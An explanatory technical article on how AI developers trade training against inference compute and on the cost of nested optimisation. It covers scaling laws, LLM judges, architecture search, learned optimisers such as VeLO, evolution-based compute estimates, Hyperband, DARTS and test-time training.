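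The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks with the largest training budget, 2.56 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and an inference budget of 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations per token. This inference budget is enough for 27 samples from a 37-million-parameter model, but only one from a 901-million-parameter model. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter.

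| Task | Best overtrained model | Model chosen by Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| SciQ after fine-tuning | 66.8% (84 million) | 57.6% (347 million) |
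| School science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy after fine-tuning | 8.2% (37 million) | 3.4% (455 million) |

Some of these scores are tiny because the models had to write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. On those tasks, a ratio of two or five is weak evidence that anyone could use the model. The results for LAMBADA and arithmetic are more convincing.

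Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, even though earlier work had found them harder to fine-tune. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on three of the tasks, training either on the whole text or only on the answers (the table shows the latter). On all three tasks, the best models were somewhat less overtrained than before fine-tuning, but still much smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size.

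To test the laws on models outside the fit, the team refitted both laws to the 85 existing models and used them to predict the results of the overtrained models. The average error was 2.8% for the first law and 8.4% for the second, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

The forecasts for large models are much less certain. The team extended both laws to training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 400,000 times the largest run in the data, with an inference budget equal to one pass through Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. Both laws again favoured far smaller models trained on far more data. At that scale, 20 tokens per parameter would mean about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. A model a tenth of the size would need 58 trillion tokens to use the same training budget, and a developer may not have that much good text.

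Pass@k also assumes a perfect verifier, and the inference budget excludes the compute used to check answers. Both simplifications favour small models, which need more samples and produce more wrong answers for the verifier to reject.

### Hard problems and imperfect judges

On hard problems, where the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is small, extra training can save many attempts. Raising p from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success from about 6,900 to about 690, and every later user with the same problem benefits from this reduction.

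*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies how training changes the value of extra samples over a set of problems. If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average failure rate over the set falls more slowly, roughly as k<sup>−β</sup>, because the easy problems are soon solved and those with p near zero remain. Halving the average failure rate takes twice as many samples if β = 1 and four times as many if β = 1/2.

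In Levi's model, the exponent depends on training. A poorly trained model fails on many problems that are not especially hard, and these failures slow the decline in the failure rate. As training removes these errors, the exponent rises to a limit that depends only on how many inherently hard problems there are. A developer should therefore train until the exponent is close to this limit, and only then put more compute into samples. Training beyond that point still lowers the failure rate, but no longer makes it fall faster with k.

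Levi derived this for a linear model with a perfect verifier, so it is only a hypothesis about language models. Two small experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a small language model learned school mathematics from between 10 and 6,309 example solutions written by a larger one. With more examples, the failure rate fell faster as k grew, and then the improvement levelled off.

The first law of Roberts and colleagues has no such effect, because its exponent γ is the same for every model. Their second law allows for it, because for large k its failure rate falls roughly as k<sup>−u</sup>, and u depends on the model's size and training data. But the first law predicted the overtrained models better, so it's unclear from their data whether the exponent changes.

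Drawing more samples can increase the error if the judge that selects among them is inaccurate. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a linear model that draws k answers and selects among them by a judge's score. If the judge is perfect and the model always takes the highest-scoring answer, the error eventually falls as 1/k<sup>2</sup>, so doubling the samples cuts the error to a quarter. If the judge is sufficiently inaccurate, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the judge overrates. Selecting less strictly by score reduces this problem, and there is a best degree of strictness.

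They similarly found that accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics questions and a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers. With a judge trained to check each step of a solution, the error kept falling almost steadily.

In Halder and Pehlevan's model, when the judge is perfect and the data are plentiful, increasing the number of samples by a given percentage reduces the error much more than increasing the training data by the same percentage. This advantage shrinks as the task becomes harder, which in the model means that the answers are noisier. Because the comparison is in percentages, a developer would still need to know what an extra sample and an extra training example cost.

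## Why nested optimisation multiplies cost

Training sets a model's parameters, but a developer has to choose its *hyperparameters*, such as the number of layers, the step size and the batch size. The only sure way to judge a set of hyperparameters is to train a model with them and measure the result. Choosing them is therefore a *nested optimisation*, in which an outer loop searches over candidates and has to run another optimisation, the inner loop, to judge each one.

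### Two levels and their product

With two levels, nested optimisation is also called *bilevel* optimisation. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the search for the best network design as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(a),\, a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

The outer loop chooses a design a from the allowed designs, and the inner loop trains that design's parameters w, measuring error on the training data. The outer loop measures error on separate validation data, because otherwise it would favour designs that memorise their training examples.

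The time or compute needed for nested optimisation is the number of outer candidates times the number of inner steps times the amount each step takes. With five hyperparameters and five values to try for each, there are 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 combinations, each needing a complete training run. If a run takes 10,000 steps of a tenth of a second, it lasts 17 minutes, and running all the combinations one after another takes 36 days. A sixth hyperparameter would raise this to six months. Comparing 20 different ways of searching for the original five hyperparameters would add a third level and take two years, because each search takes 36 days.

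If each of k nested levels takes n steps, the total work is n<sup>k</sup>, which grows exponentially with the number of levels. A chess search has the same form because the best move depends on the opponent's best reply, which depends on the player's best answer to it, and each move ahead adds another level.

Nesting can multiply elapsed time as well as operations. The 3,125 runs don't depend on each other, so 3,125 machines could finish them in 17 minutes. A search that uses earlier results to choose later candidates may need far fewer runs, but each round can't start until the previous one finishes. Fifty such rounds would require 500,000 training steps, one after another.

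Multiplying the number of outer steps by the compute for one full inner run gives the exact total only if every inner loop starts from scratch and runs to completion. Most alternatives that use less compute drop one of these conditions.

### Harder problems at every level

Adding a level can also make a problem harder in the sense of complexity theory. In a *linear program*, the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Nesting one linear program inside another can make the problem NP-hard.

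The problem of dividing stones into two piles of equal weight shows why. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the share of stone i that goes on the left pile, from 0 to 1, and require the left pile to have half the total weight. This is easy if stones can be cut. An inner optimiser then makes each number y<sub>i</sub> as large as possible, subject to y<sub>i</sub> ≤ x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1 − x<sub>i</sub>, so y<sub>i</sub> equals the smaller of the two limits. That limit is zero only if the stone stays whole. An outer optimiser that chooses the shares to minimise the sum of the y<sub>i</sub> therefore reaches zero exactly when whole stones can be divided equally. Deciding whether they can is NP-hard, so solving the pair of programs is NP-hard too, even though every formula in them is linear.

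Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that each level added to a nested linear program moves the worst case one step up the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of complexity classes that begins with P and NP. The class after NP contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" As with P and NP, nobody has proved that each class is harder than the one before. Jeroslow's result covers exact answers in the worst case. A developer tuning hyperparameters accepts approximate answers at both levels, so the number of training runs usually matters more than the complexity class.

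### What happens when the inner loop stops early

Stopping each inner run early reduces the total computation, but it can make the outer loop choose the wrong candidate. For example, a small step size often lowers the error more slowly at first than a large one but reaches a better result in the end. If the outer loop stops every run after a tenth of its steps, it will tend to choose a step size that is too large, however many values it tries.

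Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, worked out the price of such errors for nested averages. *Monte Carlo* methods estimate an average from random samples. In one of their examples, a treatment centre wants to know how many cancer patients will receive chemotherapy under a new policy. For each patient, a clinician averages over many simulated responses to estimate the chance of success, and treats the patient if this chance is above a threshold. The centre then averages these decisions over patients. In general, the quantity to estimate is

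$$I = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[f\big(y,\; \mathbb{E}_z[\phi(y, z)]\big)\Big],$$

where y describes the patient, z is what the clinician can't observe, φ is the simulated result and f turns the inner average into a decision.

A noisy inner average usually biases the outer one. Suppose the true inner average is zero, each inner sample is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and f squares the result, so the right answer is zero. With ten inner samples, the expected value of the squared average is 0.1, and more outer samples only give a more precise estimate of 0.1. Rainforth and colleagues prove that there is always a bias of this kind if f is strictly convex or strictly concave. Picking a winner has a similar effect, because the best of 3,125 noisy scores is probably higher than that candidate's true score.

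The bias disappears only if the number of inner samples grows along with the number of outer samples. With N outer samples and M inner samples for each, the mean squared error is at most of order 1/N + 1/M<sup>2</sup> if f is smooth. Cutting this error tenfold then takes ten times as many outer samples and about 3.2 (√10) times as many inner samples for each, or about 32 times the computation. A second level of nesting multiplies the computation by about another 3.2.

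Here, "smooth" means that f is continuously differentiable in the inner average and has a bounded second derivative. If f is only Lipschitz, the bound weakens to 1/N + 1/M, and every level adds a full factor of ten.

| Levels of nesting | Compute for a tenfold cut in mean squared error, smooth f | The same, f only Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 10× |
| 1 | 32× | 100× |
| 2 | 100× | 1,000× |
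| 3 | 316× | 10,000× |

These figures come from upper bounds on the error, so a particular problem might need less. In tests with one and two levels, though, the measured errors fell at the rates for smooth functions, even in the cancer example, where f jumps from "don't treat" to "treat" and satisfies neither condition. The rates also apply to large budgets. With small budgets, the best split between inner and outer samples differed noticeably from the theoretical one.

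The extra computation is unnecessary when f is linear. One inner sample for each outer sample is then enough, because an average of averages is an average over everything. When f is a square, multiplying two independent inner samples gives the right answer on average, which is zero in the example with +1 and −1. These methods rarely work for optimisation, because choosing the smallest of several values isn't a linear operation.

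### Differentiating through the inner loop

A grid is hopeless for an outer loop with thousands of variables, so developers would like a gradient. They can get one by treating the whole inner run as a single long calculation and applying backpropagation to it, which they call *unrolling*. If λ stands for the outer variables and θ<sub>t</sub> for the model's parameters after t inner steps, the gradient of the final error L is in essence the one that Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) give in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*:

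$$\frac{dL}{d\lambda} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_T} \left( \prod_{i=k+1}^{T} \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \theta_{i-1}} \right) \frac{\partial \theta_k}{\partial \lambda}.$$

Each term follows a change in λ that affects step k through all the later steps to the end of training.

This takes a lot of memory, because every factor in the product depends on the parameters at that step. For a model with 10 million parameters of four bytes each, one copy takes 40 megabytes and 10,000 copies take 400 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results inside the network. As in ordinary backpropagation, the computer can recompute some of this instead of storing it. The factors also contain second derivatives, since each training step already uses a gradient.

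The product can also explode or vanish. If each of 10,000 factors enlarges a change by 1%, the change grows by a factor of about 10<sup>43</sup>, and if each shrinks it by 1%, the change almost disappears.

This can happen even when the inner run doesn't diverge. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 on the function 4x<sup>3</sup>/3 − 3x<sup>2</sup>/2 moves x to 4x(1 − x) at every step. A run that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range. Yet from almost every starting point, a tiny change in x doubles per step on average, so the derivative after 100 steps is around 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>. The derivative is correct but useless for choosing a better starting point, because it is accurate only for extremely small changes to that point.

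Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) report in *VeLO* that training runs can be extremely sensitive to the outer variables, which often makes the outer loop very unstable. They used an evolution strategy, which adds noise to the outer variables, instead of unrolled gradients. This averages out small ripples in the objective and doesn't require storing the inner steps, but each gradient estimate still needs complete inner training runs.

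### A search for network designs on 800 GPUs

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a well-known early example of the multiplied cost. A small network, the controller, designed other networks layer by layer, choosing settings such as the height, width and number of filters. The search then trained each network for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. Reinforcement learning used this accuracy to make the controller more or less likely to produce similar designs.

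The controller received one number for every 2.25 million images processed in training. The search trained 12,800 designs, which meant processing about 29 billion images. It trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, so it needed roughly 16 successive rounds.

Sources disagree about how long this took. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) and the survey *AutoML* (2019) give 28 days, while White and colleagues give two weeks. The longer figure is more credible because Zoph and Le co-wrote the 2017 paper. It comes to 22,400 GPU-days, or 61 years on a single GPU. The 2017 paper's footnote has "GPU-hours", which must be a slip.

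After the team enlarged the best network and tuned its training settings separately, it misclassified 3.65% of the test images. This wasn't a new record, since the best human design in their comparison misclassified 3.46%, but it was impressive for a method that started with no example to copy.

A year later, Zoph and colleagues searched only for a small block that the final network repeats many times. The search took four days on 500 faster GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days. The resulting network had an error of 2.97%, or 2.40% with an additional way of varying the training images. In the original study, the controller had clearly beaten random search on a language task, but in the later one, designs drawn at random from the same set did only slightly worse than the controller's. Much of the later success therefore came from the people who chose which designs the search could consider.

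White and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. A good design is quick to find in a narrow set, while a broad set takes longer to search but might contain something new. They report that designs found by automated search had already overtaken the best human designs on many tasks. Most modern methods, however, no longer train every candidate from scratch.

### VeLO, a learned optimiser

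An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. People designed the common ones, such as Adam, and left a few hyperparameters to tune. A *learned optimiser* replaces the rule with a small neural network. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, point out that training this network is formally the same problem as choosing hyperparameters, but with many more of them. They also found that one learned optimiser made each step on a small network take more than five times as long. The difference was small on a convolutional network, where computing the gradient takes much longer.

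Google's VeLO is the largest attempt to train a learned optimiser. The inner loop trained models of many kinds, including image classifiers and language models. The outer loop adjusted VeLO to lower their error at the end of training. Every outer update combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks, and the team trained each model to completion for every gradient estimate. To reduce the compute needed, they started with small models and short runs, and chose quick tasks more often than slow ones. The outer training still occupied between 1,000 and 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for about four weeks. The team put the total at about 4,000 TPU-months, which is more than 300 years on a single chip.

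That much training is worthwhile only if many people use the result. Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks against versions of Adam with a tuned step size. Measured in training steps, VeLO was faster on all of them, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. If every step took equally long and VeLO typically saved three quarters of them, it would save as much compute as its own training used once it had replaced about 5,300 TPU-months of Adam training. It would also remove the need for tuning runs if, as Metz and colleagues say, it has nothing to tune.

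Rezk and colleagues independently tested VeLO against five standard optimisers with default settings, on four larger tasks from a public benchmark. They found that VeLO's performance does depend on a setting, the number of training steps, which the user must specify in advance. On an advertising task, VeLO missed the target for training error when given the full number of steps, but reached it in time when given 75% of that number. The opposite happened on a task with molecular graphs.

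With a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training error on one of four tasks and the lowest validation error on another. The table shows how quickly the optimisers reached target errors in elapsed time. A score of 1 means an optimiser was fastest on every task.

| Optimiser | Speed on training error | Speed on validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
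| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, told the full number of steps | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |

VeLO was slow to reduce training error, which it had been trained to do, but reached good results on new data quickly. Rezk and colleagues suggest that its speed on new data was partly luck. Several of these models overfit if trained too long, and VeLO completes fewer steps in the same time.

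On these four tasks, VeLO did not deliver the fourfold savings needed to offset the compute used to train it, even though the standard optimisers were untuned. The 83 earlier tasks were more like the ones it had trained on, so the most likely explanation is that VeLO, like the learned route-finders, loses much of its advantage on unfamiliar problems. Four tasks are a small sample, though, and VeLO's lead on validation error is a real advantage for users who care about new data.

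### Evolution as a nested search

Evolution is a much larger nested optimisation, with natural selection as the outer loop and each animal's learning during its lifetime as the inner loop. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used evolution to estimate how much compute might be enough to develop AI that transforms society as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at a time, most of them tiny worms, each with a nervous system that performs about 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second. Over roughly a billion years this comes to around 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

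That is billions of times the 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated as the limit for a three-month training run. Cotra treated her figure as a high estimate and gave it only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. Engineers might search far more efficiently than natural selection, but her figure covers only the animals' nervous systems and leaves out the compute needed to simulate a world for them to live in.

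In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that developers won't use such a search to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He objects to the idea that an outer loop could invent the learning algorithm itself while its programmers have no idea how it works, but not to automated tuning of a method that people have designed.

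Byrnes's main reason is the length of each trial. To judge a candidate algorithm, the outer loop would have to let it learn about the world from scratch. People need years for this, and he expects early versions of an AGI algorithm to need at least weeks or months, and quite possibly more than a year. Programmers would look at each result, think about what went wrong and fix it by hand rather than wait decades for an outer loop to make a few dozen changes.

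As a rough calculation, if each trial takes a month, a search can run 120 trials in sequence over ten years. If each trial shows only whether a version beats the last one, the search gains at most 120 bits of information. Testing 1,000 versions in parallel each month and keeping the best gains about ten bits a month, because 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000. The total is then 1,200 bits, or 150 letters of ordinary computer text, for a thousand times the compute. Detailed scores would provide more information, but probably not enough to design a complicated algorithm from scratch.

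Byrnes adds that automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are less suited to it because they take a long time to run and are based on fairly simple principles. He also expects an algorithm inside a neural network to run much more slowly than one that programmers understand and can fit to their hardware.

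One reader of the essay objected that an evolutionary search had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method for learning from delayed rewards. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen among fewer than 2<sup>104</sup> candidates, and that its designers had made sure the known method was one of them. The search had therefore supplied at most 104 bits of information, while people had written the thousands of lines of code around it. This answers that example well, but it doesn't show how far a larger search with quick trials could go.

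Another reader raised a stronger objection based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so ordinary training had already produced something that learns, without anyone programming it to. Whether such networks optimise internally is a separate question. If learning happens this way, each inner trial lasts one prompt instead of a lifetime, so Byrnes's estimate of weeks or months doesn't apply. The same reader thought slow progress in this field was a reason to raise the compute estimate from perhaps 10<sup>28</sup> operations to 10<sup>33</sup>, but not to rule out the approach.

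Byrnes answered that GPT-3 can't keep building new knowledge on top of old without changes to its parameters, as a person does when learning linear algebra over months. Another reader suggested that an external memory the model can read and write could serve the same purpose as those changes. They did not settle this, and the time and compute needed for an evolution-like search depend heavily on it. If learning within a prompt is enough, each trial takes little of either. The dispute about running speed also went unresolved, with one side expecting a loss of several orders of magnitude and the other a factor well below ten.

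Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares the inner loop of learning within a lifetime with the outer loop of evolution. The "sharp left turn" is the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead during development, as human abilities did once culture took off. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Death then erases what the brain has learned. Culture let people pass on some of that learning, which preserved a huge amount of progress that had previously been lost.

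Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste to recover, because they don't divide their compute among millions of short-lived learners. They get better results by training one large model. He cites a method called MAML, which used 10 to 40 times as much compute in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

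Since then, developers have begun to train models by reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, which brings back some of the nesting. A model may write many thousands of tokens before training adjusts its parameters. This longer inner loop makes training more like evolution in one respect, but the model keeps its earlier training from one attempt to the next, and the updates can use the reasoning itself as well as whether the answer was right. A failed attempt therefore wastes one chain of thought, whereas in evolution it wastes a whole lifetime of learning.

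## How nested optimisation is made affordable

Developers rarely train every candidate to completion, because they usually need only a ranking of the candidates or a direction in which to improve the current one. Much less training can provide either, though with some error.

### Stopping poor runs early

Some hyperparameter settings are so bad that a short run is enough to reject them. *Successive halving* trains many settings briefly, drops the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. It is hard to choose how many settings to start with, because a large number leaves little training for each before the first cut, and a small number may not include a good one.

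*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids having to choose how many settings to start with by trying several numbers. In the paper's example, one unit of training is one pass through the data, a full run takes 81 units, and each cut keeps about a third of the settings.

| Settings at the start | Units of training before the first cut | Settings trained to the end | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
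| 81 | 1 | 1 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | no cut | 5 | 405 |

The totals assume that every round trains its settings from scratch. Together, the five rows cover 128 settings and 1,701 units of training, equal to 21 full runs.

An early cut can drop the better setting if it improves slowly. If two settings would end at 10% and 12% error, a cut is certain to keep the better one only once each is within one percentage point of its final error. A setting with a small step size may need most of its run to get that close. The rows with later cuts protect against this, and Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband needs only logarithmically more training than successive halving with the best starting number of settings.

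Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times as fast as random search on three sets of images. But a method that combined early stopping with predictions about which settings to try next did better than Hyperband on photographs of house numbers.

### Sharing weights between candidates

In 2018 Hieu Pham and colleagues introduced ENAS, a method for comparing network designs without training each one. It treats every design as a part of one large network. The computer trains the large network's weights while switching between designs, then scores each design by running it with these shared weights. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, compared with 2,000 GPU-days for Zoph and colleagues' search the year before. The resulting network misclassified 2.89% of the test photographs.

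DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu and colleagues published the same year, replaces the choice between designs with a gradient. Each connection in the network computes a weighted mixture of all the allowed operations, and the outer loop adjusts the mixing weights α. Instead of training the parameters w to the end for every α, it takes a single training step:

$$w^*(\alpha) \approx w - \xi\, \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),$$

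where ξ is the step size. At the end, the operations with the largest weights form the final design. This took four GPU-days and reached an error of 2.76%.

Shared weights are a compromise between many designs, so ranking designs by them can give the wrong order. In 2019, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues trained designs separately and found that the ranking under shared weights hardly reflected how well the designs performed when trained on their own. The same year, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar drew designs at random, scored them with shared weights, and reached an error of 2.85%, about as good as ENAS. Sharing weights saved a great deal of compute, but using a more sophisticated search than random selection added little.

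DARTS can fail much more badly. In 2020 Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang published the results of training all 15,625 designs in a small search space. The best design classified 94.4% of test photographs correctly, and random search found designs that averaged 93.7%. DARTS chose one that scored 54.3%, because it filled the network with connections that pass their input on unchanged. These connections helped while the shared weights were still training, but a network made almost entirely of them can't learn much.

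### Tuning small models and extrapolating

A developer can also run the outer loop on small models, then train a large model with the best settings. This usually fails because the best step size changes with the width of the layers. In a layer of width n, each unit adds up n weighted inputs. Adam changes every weight by about the same amount, and the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one update moves the sum by an amount proportional to n. The step size for these weights has to shrink as 1/n to keep the effect of an update constant.

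Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for each type of layer. In 2022 they used them to transfer settings between models, and called the method *μTransfer*. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% of the compute for the large training run, and the large model did better than the original GPT-3 model of the same size. The theory covers only width, so the evidence for transfer to deeper networks and longer runs comes from experiments. Settings that limit overfitting don't transfer well, because their best values depend on the size of the model and the amount of data.

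Scaling laws go further by predicting how well the large model will perform as well as how to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can compare two ways of training by fitting a curve to small runs of each, as Jones did with small Hex boards.

A small error in the fitted curve can become a large one when the curve is extrapolated to a full-size model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as the 0.73 power of training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent at about 0.5. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 155 times as large according to the first fit and 32 times as large according to the second. DeepMind tested the later estimate by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters,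 with the same amount of compute as its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and Chinchilla did better. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the discrepancy to Kaplan's small runs being badly tuned, because their step sizes didn't follow a schedule matched to the length of each run.

### Gradients without the whole inner run

Unrolling needs the parameters from every inner step. *Implicit differentiation* needs only the final ones. If the inner loop has reached a minimum w\*, the gradient of the training error there is zero, and it must stay zero when an outer variable λ changes slightly and w\* moves with it. This determines how fast w\* moves, and gives

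$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{d\lambda} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \lambda} - \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w}\, H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial w\, \partial \lambda},$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to w.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and training error (w − 2)<sup>2</sup> + λw<sup>2</sup>, where λ penalises large values of w. When λ = 1, the minimum is at w = 1. The second derivative there is H = 2 + 2λ = 4 and the mixed derivative is 2w = 2, so w\* falls at a rate of 2/4 = 0.5 per unit of λ. The calculation does not depend on how the inner loop found the minimum or how many steps it took.

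For a model with 10 million parameters, H has 10<sup>14</sup> entries, which is too many to store. The computer can instead multiply H by a vector without storing H, which takes about as long as computing a few gradients, and repeat this to approximate the term with H<sup>−1</sup>. Jonathan Lorraine, Paul Vicol and David Duvenaud used this method in 2020 to tune millions of hyperparameters at once. It needs enough memory for a few copies of the parameters, whereas unrolling 10,000 steps needs enough for 10,000 copies.

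The error comes partly from this approximation and partly from inner runs that stop before the minimum. If the run in the example stops at w = 1.2, the formula gives a slope of −0.6 instead of −0.5. The formula also can't be used to tune some hyperparameters. The step size, for instance, affects how the inner loop reaches a minimum but not where the minimum is, so the formula gives it a gradient of zero.

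A developer who wants to tune the step size can differentiate through a short stretch of training. Unrolling 20 steps instead of 10,000 takes a five-hundredth of the memory, and the derivative is much less likely to explode. But the outer loop then optimises for results within those 20 steps. Yuhuai Wu and colleagues showed in 2018 that this makes it reduce the step size too soon, because smaller steps damp the gradient noise immediately, while the benefit of larger steps builds slowly and appears later.

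Better software can also reduce the memory and time needed without adding any error. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) describes a more efficient order for calculating these nested derivatives, which cut memory use by up to a factor of ten and elapsed time by 25%.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used that software to learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm. People normally write the loss function that an agent reduces as it learns from rewards. Here a neural network, the *meta-network*, defines the loss from the agent's predictions and rewards. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network to update their parameters. The outer loop estimates how changing the meta-network would have improved the agents' performance, and adjusts the meta-network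 accordingly.

This is a nested optimisation in which every agent has its own parameters and learns by gradient steps. The team avoided a complete training run before each outer-loop update by unrolling only a short window of each agent's updates and changing the rule while the agents were still learning.

According to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), the largest run used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. That is about 170 core-months. VeLO used some 4,000 TPU-months, but the chips and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

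Oh and colleagues learned a rule on 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents in two other collections of environments. They report that their rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that adding more environments to the outer loop improved the rules. The tests on unfamiliar environments matter most, since VeLO did much worse on kinds of task it had not trained on.

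Smaller versions need far less hardware. *GREMLIN* (2026) followed the same procedure with agents that received short lists of numbers instead of images. Discovery took 616 GPU-hours on eight GPUs, or a little over three days. The agents had shorter lifetimes than in the original, mainly to save compute, which gave the outer loop less data on their later learning.

The length of the inner run mattered just as much in an earlier search. In 2021, Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reported good loss functions after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. The search took about three days on ordinary processors because the environments were simple enough for agents to learn quickly.

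### Models that train while they read

A language model can also run an inner loop while it is in use. In *test-time training*, the model takes gradient steps on the text in its prompt before continuing that text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses this to replace part of attention, which compares each new token with all earlier tokens.

The model attends only to the most recent 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens, it takes a gradient step to predict those tokens better, which stores some of their content in its parameters. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the inner loop has 128 steps. Updating after every token would have required 128,000 steps, one after another, and a single unusual token could have made the gradient explode.

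The outer loop differentiates through the inner steps to train the initial parameters, so that the model predicts well after those steps. In a small test on a model without attention, inner steps hardly helped when they started from ordinary initial parameters, but came close to the accuracy of full attention when they started from parameters trained by the outer loop.

Nested optimisation is practical because the inner loop is short, runs on text the model has to process anyway, and updates only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. In a 24-layer model, updating six layers was enough for the model to benefit from long prompts, and updating twelve did no better.

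With 3 billion parameters, a model using test-time training processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, and predicted text slightly better. But its parameters kept only a compressed version of what it had read. When a passkey was hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time, compared with 6% for the model using test-time training.

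Training is 3.4 times slower on sequences of 8,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA, where some of the team work, because the standard fast software for attention doesn't support gradients of gradients. Most of the training used sequences of that length, and training on longer ones used only about 5% as many tokens. A developer would pay considerably more for training to save time on long prompts, and users who need exact details from those prompts would still want full attention.

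Not everything that researchers describe as an inner loop adds computation. Suppose a layer stores a value v under a key k by adjusting a matrix W to reduce ½‖Wk − v‖<sup>2</sup>. If W starts at zero and the gradient is always taken there, a step of size η for every token gives

$$W = \eta \sum_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

The running sum in *linear attention*, an older and faster alternative to ordinary attention, can be described as gradient descent or as addition, and the computer does the same work in either case. Tandon and colleagues note that even ordinary attention fits a similar description.

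Google's *Nested Learning*, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues presented in 2025, extends the description to the whole of deep learning. It treats a model and its optimiser as a set of optimisations, each updating at its own rate. Momentum, the running average of recent gradients that many optimisers keep, counts as one of them, but it still takes the same few operations. The many "levels" in Nested Learning are therefore not evidence that deep nesting now takes little compute. The description also led to a new design, called Hope, in which some blocks of the network update more often than others as the model reads. Those updates take extra computation, which should be included in the total.

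### Language models that propose programs

The outer loop can use fewer trials if its proposals are better. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to generate these proposals. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system picks some of the better programs from its pool, has a language model modify them, and runs the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool.

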